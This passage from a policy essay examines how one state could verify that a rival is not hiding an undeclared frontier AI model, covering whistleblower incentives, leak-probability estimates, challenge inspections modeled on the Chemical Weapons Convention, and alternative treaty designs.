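Many of these people wouldn't realize they had seen a violation, so Baker and colleagues would let employees privately compare the declaration with what they know. An employee would read the relevant entries on a guarded computer. A representative of each state would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. A technician who had installed 500 servers might notice that the declaration listed only 400.

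A witness's testimony would rarely be conclusive, but it could help inspectors decide which building to visit or which records to request. Someone who brought out the model's weights would have much stronger evidence, but would also be giving state A's model to its rival. Baker and colleagues would therefore not protect whistleblowers' transfers of models, data or code unless they went through a system that kept the contents confidential.

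### What would make an insider report it?

Speaking up can cost employees money even when nothing is classified. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he wouldn't sign a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the law gave him little protection. US rules for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the dangers AI researchers worry about aren't illegal.

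A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. California's SB 53 sets a higher bar, protecting safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic. Neither standard quite covers an engineer who knows that a model is missing from the declaration but not whether it is dangerous, so an agreement would need to protect reports of a false declaration whether or not they allege a danger.

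Domestic channels also send reports to the insider's own government, which may be the one hiding the model. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices anonymously through a secure portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Such reports might expose a company that was deceiving its own government. But if state A's government were hiding the model, an insider would need to contact state B or a joint inspection body, which would probably be a serious crime today for someone with a security clearance. State A would have to promise in the agreement not to punish such contact, and insiders would have to believe the promise.

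Scher suggests copying the reward program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million.

The same percentages would produce much smaller rewards under current AI laws. SB 53's maximum fine would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. A state that broke an AI agreement might pay no fine, so the parties would need a separate reward fund. Large rewards could also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. Somebody in a military project might value a safe place to live more than money. Scher proposes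 guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

State A might also prevent insiders from contacting inspectors. Encrypted messages don't protect somebody whose computer is compromised or whose desk is on camera. Baker and colleagues would require state A to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so a long conversation wouldn't reveal who had talked.

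State A would still choose whom to send. Inspectors could compare its list with publication records, social media and the usual size of such teams, and could check that visitors knew enough to do their supposed jobs. These checks would work fairly well for a famous company, but less well for a military unit whose members had never published anything.

### Twenty insiders or five hundred

Suppose *n* people know about the hidden model, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one report is

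1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, State B has about an 18% chance of hearing from at least one insider when there are 20, and a 99.3% chance when there are 500. The chance reaches 95% at about 300 insiders.

A 1% chance per person may be much too high. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula to estimate leak rates from secrets that eventually came out. These included the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Each took about six years to come out. The table applies Grimes's rates to the hidden model.

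| Chance that one person reports in a year | With 20 insiders | With 500 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 18% | 99.3% |
| 0.0245% (FBI case) | 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.0004% (PRISM case) | 0.008% | 0.2% |

Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made the rates low. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, although far fewer probably knew about the program. But he used only secrets that somebody exposed, so the rates would be too high if many others never came out. The true rate for a secret AI project could be well outside this range. The six-year delays are also discouraging, because a report that late would probably concern a model that had been obsolete for years.

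The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently, but in a classified program the same security office screens everyone, and everyone faces the same threat of prison. Suppose there is a 50% chance that these measures silence everybody, and otherwise each insider has a 2% chance of reporting. Each insider's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of hearing from at least one of 500 people falls from 99.3% to about 50%. With 20 people it barely changes, from 18% to 17%. Adding more insiders therefore raises the chance of a report much less if they all have the same reasons to keep quiet.

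Classified programs also compartmentalize information, so each person knows only what their task requires. A project might employ 500 people, of whom only 20 know its purpose. The other 480 might still notice something useful, such as an unexplained delivery, but state B would have to hear from several of them and combine their accounts.

The chance of at least one false report, like that of a true one, rises with the number of workers. If state A had 10,000 AI workers and each had a 0.01% chance of making a false accusation in a year, by mistake or out of malice, state B would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one, so it couldn't treat a single anonymous report as proof of a violation.

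Automation could greatly reduce the number of insiders who might report a covert project. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, replacing 480 of 500 insiders with AI systems would cut the chance of at least one report from 99.3% to 18%. Scher expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then still need chips, but few or no human researchers.

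Baker and colleagues think that some people would remain involved, including leaders, maintenance staff and those who oversee the model's use. They also mention that AI systems working as engineers could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. State A could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

More people would also know about the model once it was in use. If 300 officers relied on it and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would. In practice the individual chance would probably be lower, since the officers would have security clearances and might assume that the model was legal. But sources among them could reveal the model's everyday use, which compute accounting would almost certainly miss.

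### Interviews and intelligence gathering

Interviews might reveal an undeclared model even if the people interviewed don't intend to expose it. Inspectors could ask researchers what they have worked on since the agreement began, then check whether their answers contradict the declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

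Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would help protect state A against inspectors seeking trade secrets, but few people would admit to secret military work in front of their own officials. Baker and colleagues suggest holding the interview in private and agreeing on the permitted questions in advance. State A could ask its employees afterward whether the inspectors had kept to those questions.

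Suppose 20 of state A's 10,000 AI researchers work on the hidden model. Inspectors who interviewed 1,000 researchers at random would have an 88% chance of meeting at least one of the 20, but that person could lie. US intelligence agencies screen their own staff with polygraphs, but Scher acknowledges that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. If a test wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, testing the 1,000 researchers would produce about 100 false suspects. Scher would still fund research into better methods, since even weak evidence could justify further investigation. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing such methods, because governments could abuse a reliable lie detector.

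National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications, break into computers, and look for payments for chip rentals or new staff, all without state A's permission. Scher estimates that probably tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and fewer can advance the most capable models. An agency could therefore start with known experts and watch for any who changed jobs without explanation. It would have more trouble identifying people state A had trained in secret.

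Finding AI research is probably harder than finding a weapons program, because data centers and chips are its only physically noticeable inputs. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Satellites and electricity records would not reliably reveal a cluster that small, but someone who worked there could report it.

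Intelligence often gave nuclear inspectors their first lead to a hidden site. But state B may be unable to show its evidence of a hidden model without exposing its source, and other countries would then have to take its word. Baker and colleagues point out that third countries might still rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. An operation to copy documents about a hidden model also looks much like one to steal the model. Cold War treaties protected each side's satellites from interference, but state A is unlikely to give the same protection to state B's hackers inside its AI companies.

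Scher's remaining mechanisms depend even more on state A's cooperation. An international judge, appointed with state A's consent, could issue search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections are a precedent. They come at short notice and a state can't refuse them, but no government has ever requested one. An agent might also run a sting operation, pretending to recruit for a secret project to see who accepted. State A's police could do this to catch a rogue company, but if state B's agents tried it, state A would treat them as spies.

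Leaders could also declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. Scher's precedent is a 1973 order in which CIA Director James Schlesinger told staff to report activities outside the agency's charter. If the leaders had ordered the hidden model themselves, the declaration would be insincere, but it might still give a reluctant insider some justification for reporting it.

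### Results that no public model could produce

In November 2026, unreleased Anthropic models contributed to two prominent results. On November 6, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. The proof implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says the company's research system found the proof while running a non-public Anthropic model.

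On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack on two encryption standards, though it would take far too many operations to be practical. The other three support the security of lattice methods.

News of the lattice results began to leak before Anthropic published them. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers that they had seen the findings. But Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that two weeks of rumors included false claims that somebody had broken RSA, a different and widely used encryption method. An analyst in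 state B could have learned that something important was coming and still misjudged what it was.

Both companies chose to announce their results and to say that an unreleased model was involved. If PSI had published only the proof, readers would have known that the problem had been solved, but not whether an unreleased model had helped. State A would have even less reason to reveal the source, and it could credit the work to a human mathematician or a public model.

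Surprising results have also become more common. Quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson says that old problems in his field are now "dropping like flies" (Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). If two companies can solve the same problem on the same day, a proof isn't enough to identify the model that produced it.

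The most useful discoveries may also be the ones that governments keep secret. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of a discovery through classified channels and wouldn't name the affected algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The public knows about it only because officials decided to issue a warning, and a state that wanted to read its rivals' messages would have a strong reason not to.

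State B could also look for less dramatic signs. Scher mentions monitoring hiring and published research, but mostly expects publications to expose people who openly defy the rules. Nobody has measured how common the possible explanations below are.

| Possible sign | How a hidden model could cause it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific result beyond the known models | The model found it | Human insight, or a public model given more time and better tools |
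| A product that improves suddenly | The model wrote code or generated training data | Better algorithms, better data or experienced new staff |
| A laboratory that hires less but produces more | The model replaces researchers | Public AI tools, contractors or a reorganization |
| Experts who stop publishing | They joined the secret project | Commercial secrecy, a new employer or a change of career |

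### When a declared model improves too much

Scher also proposes testing models for unexplained capability gains. Under the paper's treaty, governments would restrict the computing and research that improve models. If a new model scored much higher than its predecessor, somebody might have broken a restriction.

The same test could occasionally provide evidence of an undeclared model. Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 to generate training data, and state A could similarly use its hidden model to improve a public one. State B would test the public model and compare its scores with those expected from the declared training. If the difference were large, state B would have reason to ask for the training records and find out where the data came from.

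The comparison needs a reliable prediction, which researchers don't yet know how to make. Suppose the public model performs as if it had received ten times its declared training. A hidden model may have helped, but ordinary improvements in algorithms could produce the same gain in seven months to two years at the rates of progress discussed earlier. The developer might also have found better data, trained the model on another company's public outputs, or accidentally included test questions in its training data. Scher concludes that an unexplained gain can only show that further investigation is needed.

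The test would be most informative under a treaty that had stopped AI progress, because any large gain would then be suspicious. Under an agreement that only set red lines, companies would keep improving their models legally, and state B would see unexpected gains all the time.

Scher acknowledges that inspectors still couldn't test the hidden model, and state A could keep that model's data and code out of its public products. The state's companies would lose a commercial advantage, but a military model could still be used to plan operations or find software flaws without improving any public model.

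## How sure could a rival become that nothing is hidden?

Signs like these would usually give state B a suspicion rather than proof. Suppose satellite pictures show new cooling units beside a windowless building on one of state A's army bases, and a source says that officers there use a model state A never declared. The units might serve an ordinary computer center, and the source might be wrong. State B needs a way to settle the question and, if its searches find nothing, to judge how reassured it should be.

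The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a detailed procedure for following up such a suspicion, which ends with one member demanding an inspection of another. Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such challenge inspections.

### Asking for an explanation

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, governments should, whenever possible, try to settle doubts by asking each other. A state has 10 days to answer. If the answer is unconvincing, the asking state can turn to the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees the treaty from day to day. If the doubt remains 60 days after that, the asking state can call for a special session of all the members.

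Asking a question is easy and would clear up many misunderstandings. But it also warns a guilty state, and 10 days is far longer than anyone needs to copy a model and wipe the original. The Convention therefore lets a government skip this step and demand an inspection at once. State B would probably do best to ask first if it was worried about a building full of chips, which is hard to move, and to go straight to an inspection if it was worried about a finished model.

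### From the request to the door

A government that wants a challenge inspection names the site, explains its concern and supplies its evidence. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the government making the request nor the one being inspected can vote. In an agreement between the United States and China alone, this rule would leave nobody to vote, so every inspection would go ahead unless the parties let an outside panel reject abusive requests.

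The table follows the timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, applied to state A.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | State A learns which site they want to see |
| Up to 12 hours after they land | State A must start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Up to 36 hours after | The inspectors reach the edge of the site and start watching the exits themselves |
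| Up to 108 hours after | State A must let them in |
| The next 84 hours | The inspection, unless state A agrees to extend it |
| Up to 30 days after the inspection | The final report |

State A could therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. Nuclear inspectors usually give only 24 hours' notice of complementary access. State A wouldn't have to record what left the site on the first day, and for the second day state B might have only state A's own records. Chemical inspectors consider such records worthless, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), which describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection.

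Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with state A over what they may see, much as nuclear inspectors do under managed access. State A can remove papers or admit only one inspector to a room to protect its national security, but it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. British officials who ran practice inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

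Some forms of access are much less useful than others. In the workshop's scenario, the host let inspectors into 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If all the evidence was in one room, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of seeing it. Several participants would have let them walk past all 15 open doors before choosing which rooms to enter.

### Why no government has requested one

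Scher noted in June 2026 that nobody had yet used this right to request an inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. Tucker explains that a request has political drawbacks, may expose the intelligence behind it and could provoke the accused state into demanding an inspection in return.

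A request to inspect might also achieve little. The workshop participants thought that a guilty government would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical weapons, because refusing would do less political damage than being caught. Inspectors who did get in would probably find suspicious discrepancies at most, and the public might mistake the lack of clear proof for innocence.

Syria gave governments a strong reason to use the procedure. It joined the Convention in 2013 under threat of military strikes, and by 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and doubts about whether its declaration was complete. According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, governments seem to have feared the political risk of a formal request, and a failed inspection could have discredited the procedure. The treaty's inspection body instead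 set up two missions with Syria's consent. Inspectors could then start work, but the missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Critics could also easily accuse the missions of bias, because the treaty's members had never negotiated their terms.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues against this caution. It holds that the US-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after an attack in Douma. An inspection would at least have tested the allegations about those sites before anyone destroyed them, although Syria would have had days to prepare.

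The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but U.S. law lets the President deny one on national security grounds. The United States would probably want the same exception for AI, and China would then want it too.

A yearly quota of inspections might make each request seem less like an accusation, since both sides could use up their visits routinely. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a quota in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviets offered three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted seven, and they never agreed. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which needed inspections most.

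### What inspectors could find at an AI site

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to turn off every computer in the building during an inspection, but inspectors can still take chemical samples. At a suspected AI site, the computers hold most of the evidence. If an AI agreement copied this rule, state A could hide its military model without violating the agreement.

The agreement could instead require state A to run a program that both sides had checked beforehand. The program would search the machines for large model files, compare their fingerprints with the declaration, and report only whether they all matched. Some chemical inspectors' instruments work similarly, giving a yes or no for banned substances. Tucker's participants complained that with so little information, a chemist can't tell whether the instrument is working properly. State B's inspectors would have the same problem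 with the program, and state A could also encrypt an undeclared model so that the program didn't recognize it.

| Question | Evidence at the site | What state A could do before inspectors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a large data center? | Power lines, cooling equipment, rows of racks | Very little |
| Are the chips registered? | Serial numbers | Remove unregistered chips, if there are few |
| Did somebody train a model there? | Logs, stored data, network records | Wipe the drives or prepare false records |
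| Is there an undeclared model? | The file of weights | Copy it elsewhere and delete it |
| Who worked there? | Staff lists and interviews | Transfer some people and coach the rest |

State A could send its model elsewhere in minutes. Someone could also carry it out on a drive, because the Convention doesn't let inspectors search people or private cars as they leave. The hardware is much harder to move. The 29,000 chips that trained the model would fill about 3,600 servers. Workers would have to remove 75 servers an hour to clear them all in the 48 hours before inspectors reached the gates. They would leave behind an empty hall with far more power and cooling than it needed.

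An agreement could use this by making the hardware itself a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities. Inspectors who found 1,000 chips on the army base would have proof of a breach without knowing what the chips had computed. But even this very strict draft would allow 16 unmonitored chips, enough to run one copy of state A's model.

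### Who decides what the evidence means?

Chemical weapons inspectors report what they found and how much access they had. The Executive Council then decides whether the state broke the treaty, a decision Trapp describes as political. In 2017 investigators blamed the Syrian government for a chemical attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Council adopted neither a proposal from Russia and Iran questioning the investigation nor one from the United States and three other countries holding Syria responsible.

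Two rivals would find it even harder to agree. Scher and colleagues propose a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so neither could outvote the other. State B would have to decide for itself how to respond to the evidence from the army base.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome responses. State B could first ask for an explanation, then concentrate its checks on the suspicious site or the people connected with it. It could then request more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, and in an emergency demand that state A switch off some or all of its declared clusters. This would stop any violation on those clusters but wouldn't affect a hidden site. State B could also impose a partial penalty for ambiguous evidence, so that state A couldn't carry out a serious violation as a series of doubtful ones.

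Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could make obstructing inspectors a violation. This would address the workshop's worry about guilty governments, since they could no longer escape consequences so easily by refusing entry.

### When every search finds nothing

Suppose state B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that state A has a hidden project. It uses three methods, such as satellites, chip records and human sources, which would detect such a project 50%, 40% and 30% of the time. All of the numbers in this example are invented. If the methods work independently and never give false alarms, the chance that all three miss a real project is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. If none of them raises an alarm, the chance that a project exists is

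(0.20 × 0.21) / (0.20 × 0.21 + 0.80) ≈ 5%

The result depends heavily on the methods being independent. Suppose the two weaker methods catch only projects that the strongest one would also catch. Each method still has the same detection rate, but all three miss the same project half the time. The estimate then falls only to 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%.

| Initial estimate | After no alarm, if the methods are independent | After no alarm, if all three fail together half the time |
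|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |

Detection methods could easily fail together. If state A runs a copied model on two servers, satellites, chip records and human sources could all miss the project because it needs little power, few chips and few people.

Repeating the search may not help either. If each year's results are independent, a second year without an alarm lowers the 5% estimate to about 1%. But if the methods missed the project in the first year because state A had hidden it well, they will probably miss it again, and the 11% estimate will hardly change.

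Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. State B would reach 95% in the independent case and only 89% in the other. It would also matter whether the 90% applied to each of the four parts of Baker and colleagues' verification framework or to all four together. If state B were 90% sure of each part, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only about 66% sure of all four.

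### When an alarm is false

Suppose each method also has a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm about an honest state. Three independent methods would then have a 14% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, and a 79% chance over ten years.

The table shows how state B should revise its initial estimate of 20%. The 50%, 40% and 30% figures now include every alarm raised when a project exists.

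| Result | Chance that a hidden project exists |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 6% |
| Only the weakest method raises an alarm | 33% |
| Only the strongest method raises an alarm | 54% |
| The two strongest methods raise an alarm | 94% |

One alarm would justify a visit but not a penalty, since there would still be a good chance that state A was innocent. Two independent alarms would be much stronger evidence, but state B would have to make sure they were independent. If its analysts studied the army base because a source had mentioned it, they might mistake an ordinary building for a secret data center, and both alarms would come from the same incorrect tip.

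### A finding that comes too late

State B also has to find the project in time. In the example, the three independent methods together have a 79% chance of detecting a hidden project within a year. If the chance is the same every day, the chance of finding it during the 100 days that state A needs to train its model is only 35%. Daley warns that inspectors provide "information, not a warning" if they detect a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

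AI could advance a long way during such a delay. METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On November 20, 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the table extends the trend from there.

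| Time since the project began | Chance that state B has found it | Task length at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 35% | 51 hours |
| 6 months | 54% | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 79% | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 96% | 2,700 hours |

The trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, found roughly the same rate and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures showed none by November.

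The value of a late discovery depends on what the hidden model is for. If state A's model is six months ahead of everyone else's, it can complete tasks about three times as long. State A could use that lead to find flaws in state B's networks or to build an even better model. If state B discovers the model after a year, other developers may have caught up, but state A will already have done the damage. A late discovery would be more useful if the model could help make a biological weapon, because the model would still be dangerous and state B could still try to stop its use.

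Daley therefore wants chips to report on training as it happens, along with a fast procedure for challenges and penalties that the parties have agreed on in advance. The Convention's timetable would be fast enough, since it gets inspectors inside within days, but governments have taken much longer to decide to act. Inspectors first reached Natanz six months after an opposition group revealed it. During a delay that long, the length of tasks AI can complete would triple.

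### How much assurance is enough?

Neither three nor seven was the correct number of inspections in 1963. Daley points out that seismologists could describe what their instruments might miss, but governments had to decide how much risk to accept. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it can't be verified.

Baker and colleagues are optimistic because they see six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance alone, although many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. This is a good argument for a known data center, because a network tap and a whistleblower would fail for different reasons. It is weaker for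 a hidden data center, because inspectors can't attach taps or meters to machines they haven't found. State B would then rely mostly on the three layers that involve people, and tight security could defeat all of those together.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the weakest point. As dangerous models need less computing, they expect that inspectors will still be able to monitor known chips and track new ones, but that hidden clusters will get harder to find. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they write, the system monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show". They add that inspectors who reliably tracked every new chip would have to search only for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. This would make the initial search especially important, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared model running on declared chips.

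MIRI would tolerate some hidden chips under its proposed halt to the development of superintelligence. In a post, its Technical Governance Team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The team expects this number to shrink as chips wear out, and relies on the threat of punishment, up to the destruction of a violator's data centers, to deter anyone from using the hidden chips.

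If one state controlled all of this unmonitored computing, 10,000 chips could train state A's military model in under ten months, and 500,000 could do it in six days. MIRI's proposal also restricts research, so that a secret project would struggle to improve its methods. But according to the post, these restrictions would be harder to verify once AI systems do the research.

Daley's main objection is that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose state B asks for second-by-second power readings from state A's data centers. The readings would help state B detect secret training, but they could also reveal when state A's companies train new models and how quickly its armed forces could mobilize computing power. State A might then offer only monthly totals. State B's legislators would point to the remaining uncertainty and demand inspections, which would make state A more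 worried about spying. AI adds to this worry because state B could store the readings and analyze them later with better models.

In the invented example, if state B added a fourth independent method that detected 20% of hidden projects and still found nothing, its estimate of the chance of a hidden project would fall from 5% to 4%. State A might refuse to sign because of the secrets that the method would expose to gain this one percentage point. Daley suggests designing each instrument to reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, and letting the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

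MIRI's answer to this objection depends on what leaders believe. If the US and Chinese governments both thought that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they might accept very intrusive inspections and care less about what the inspectors learned. Neither has behaved as if it believes this, so Daley's description of the bargaining is more realistic for an agreement made under today's conditions.

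### Narrower agreements

The parties could also make a narrower agreement, which might expose fewer secrets or leave out some of the claims that are hardest to check.

| Design | What state B would have to check | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Each state lists its internal models but doesn't open them to tests | That no other models exist | Whether a listed model crosses a red line |
| Military models count only if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations | That the armed forces did no undeclared training above the limit | Copies and small variants of public models |
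| Each state declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them | That no large run went undeclared | Small runs, and the use of finished models |
| Rules cover training but not use | How much computing went into training, and whether it followed the rules | Anything done with a finished model |

Listing internal models would reveal much less than opening them to tests. It would also make some evidence easier to interpret. If an insider or inspector produced an unlisted model, state B could show that state A had broken the agreement without proving that the model was dangerous. But the list would be hard to verify, because state B would still have to look for models that state A had left off, using the same methods as before.

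A limit for military models would reduce the secrets at risk and the number of sites to check. Armed forces could install public models on classified networks without telling anyone. At the efficiency assumed earlier, about 800 chips can do 10²⁵ operations in a year, so state B could ignore smaller military clusters as long as state A didn't combine them. State A's military model took 10²⁶ operations, so it would exceed the limit today. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, though, state A could train an equally capable model below the limit within seven months to about two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more military sites under inspection.

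Daley uses the third design, advance declaration of large training runs, to explore how an agreement might work. The design would allow any run that a state declared and opened to monitoring by the other side, so state A would gain only secrecy by cheating. It also focuses on large runs, which are easier to detect than almost anything else a secret project does. It would give state B early warning of stronger models, though it would miss improvements that come from letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

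Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule covered only training, inspectors wouldn't need to check what finished models do. Inspectors could also largely ignore chips whose connections make them impractical for training. State B would lose little assurance by leaving out small-scale use, since it could hardly verify that anyway. But it would also give up checks on mass deployment, which it might be able to verify.

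Of the four designs, advance declaration best matches what state B could detect, especially if it included military runs above the limit. Adding a list of internal models would help, because finding an unlisted model by chance would then be clear proof of a violation. But both states would have to want the warning that advance declaration provides. Daley notes that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to warn its rival, and Trump said in September that he wanted to preserve America's lead.
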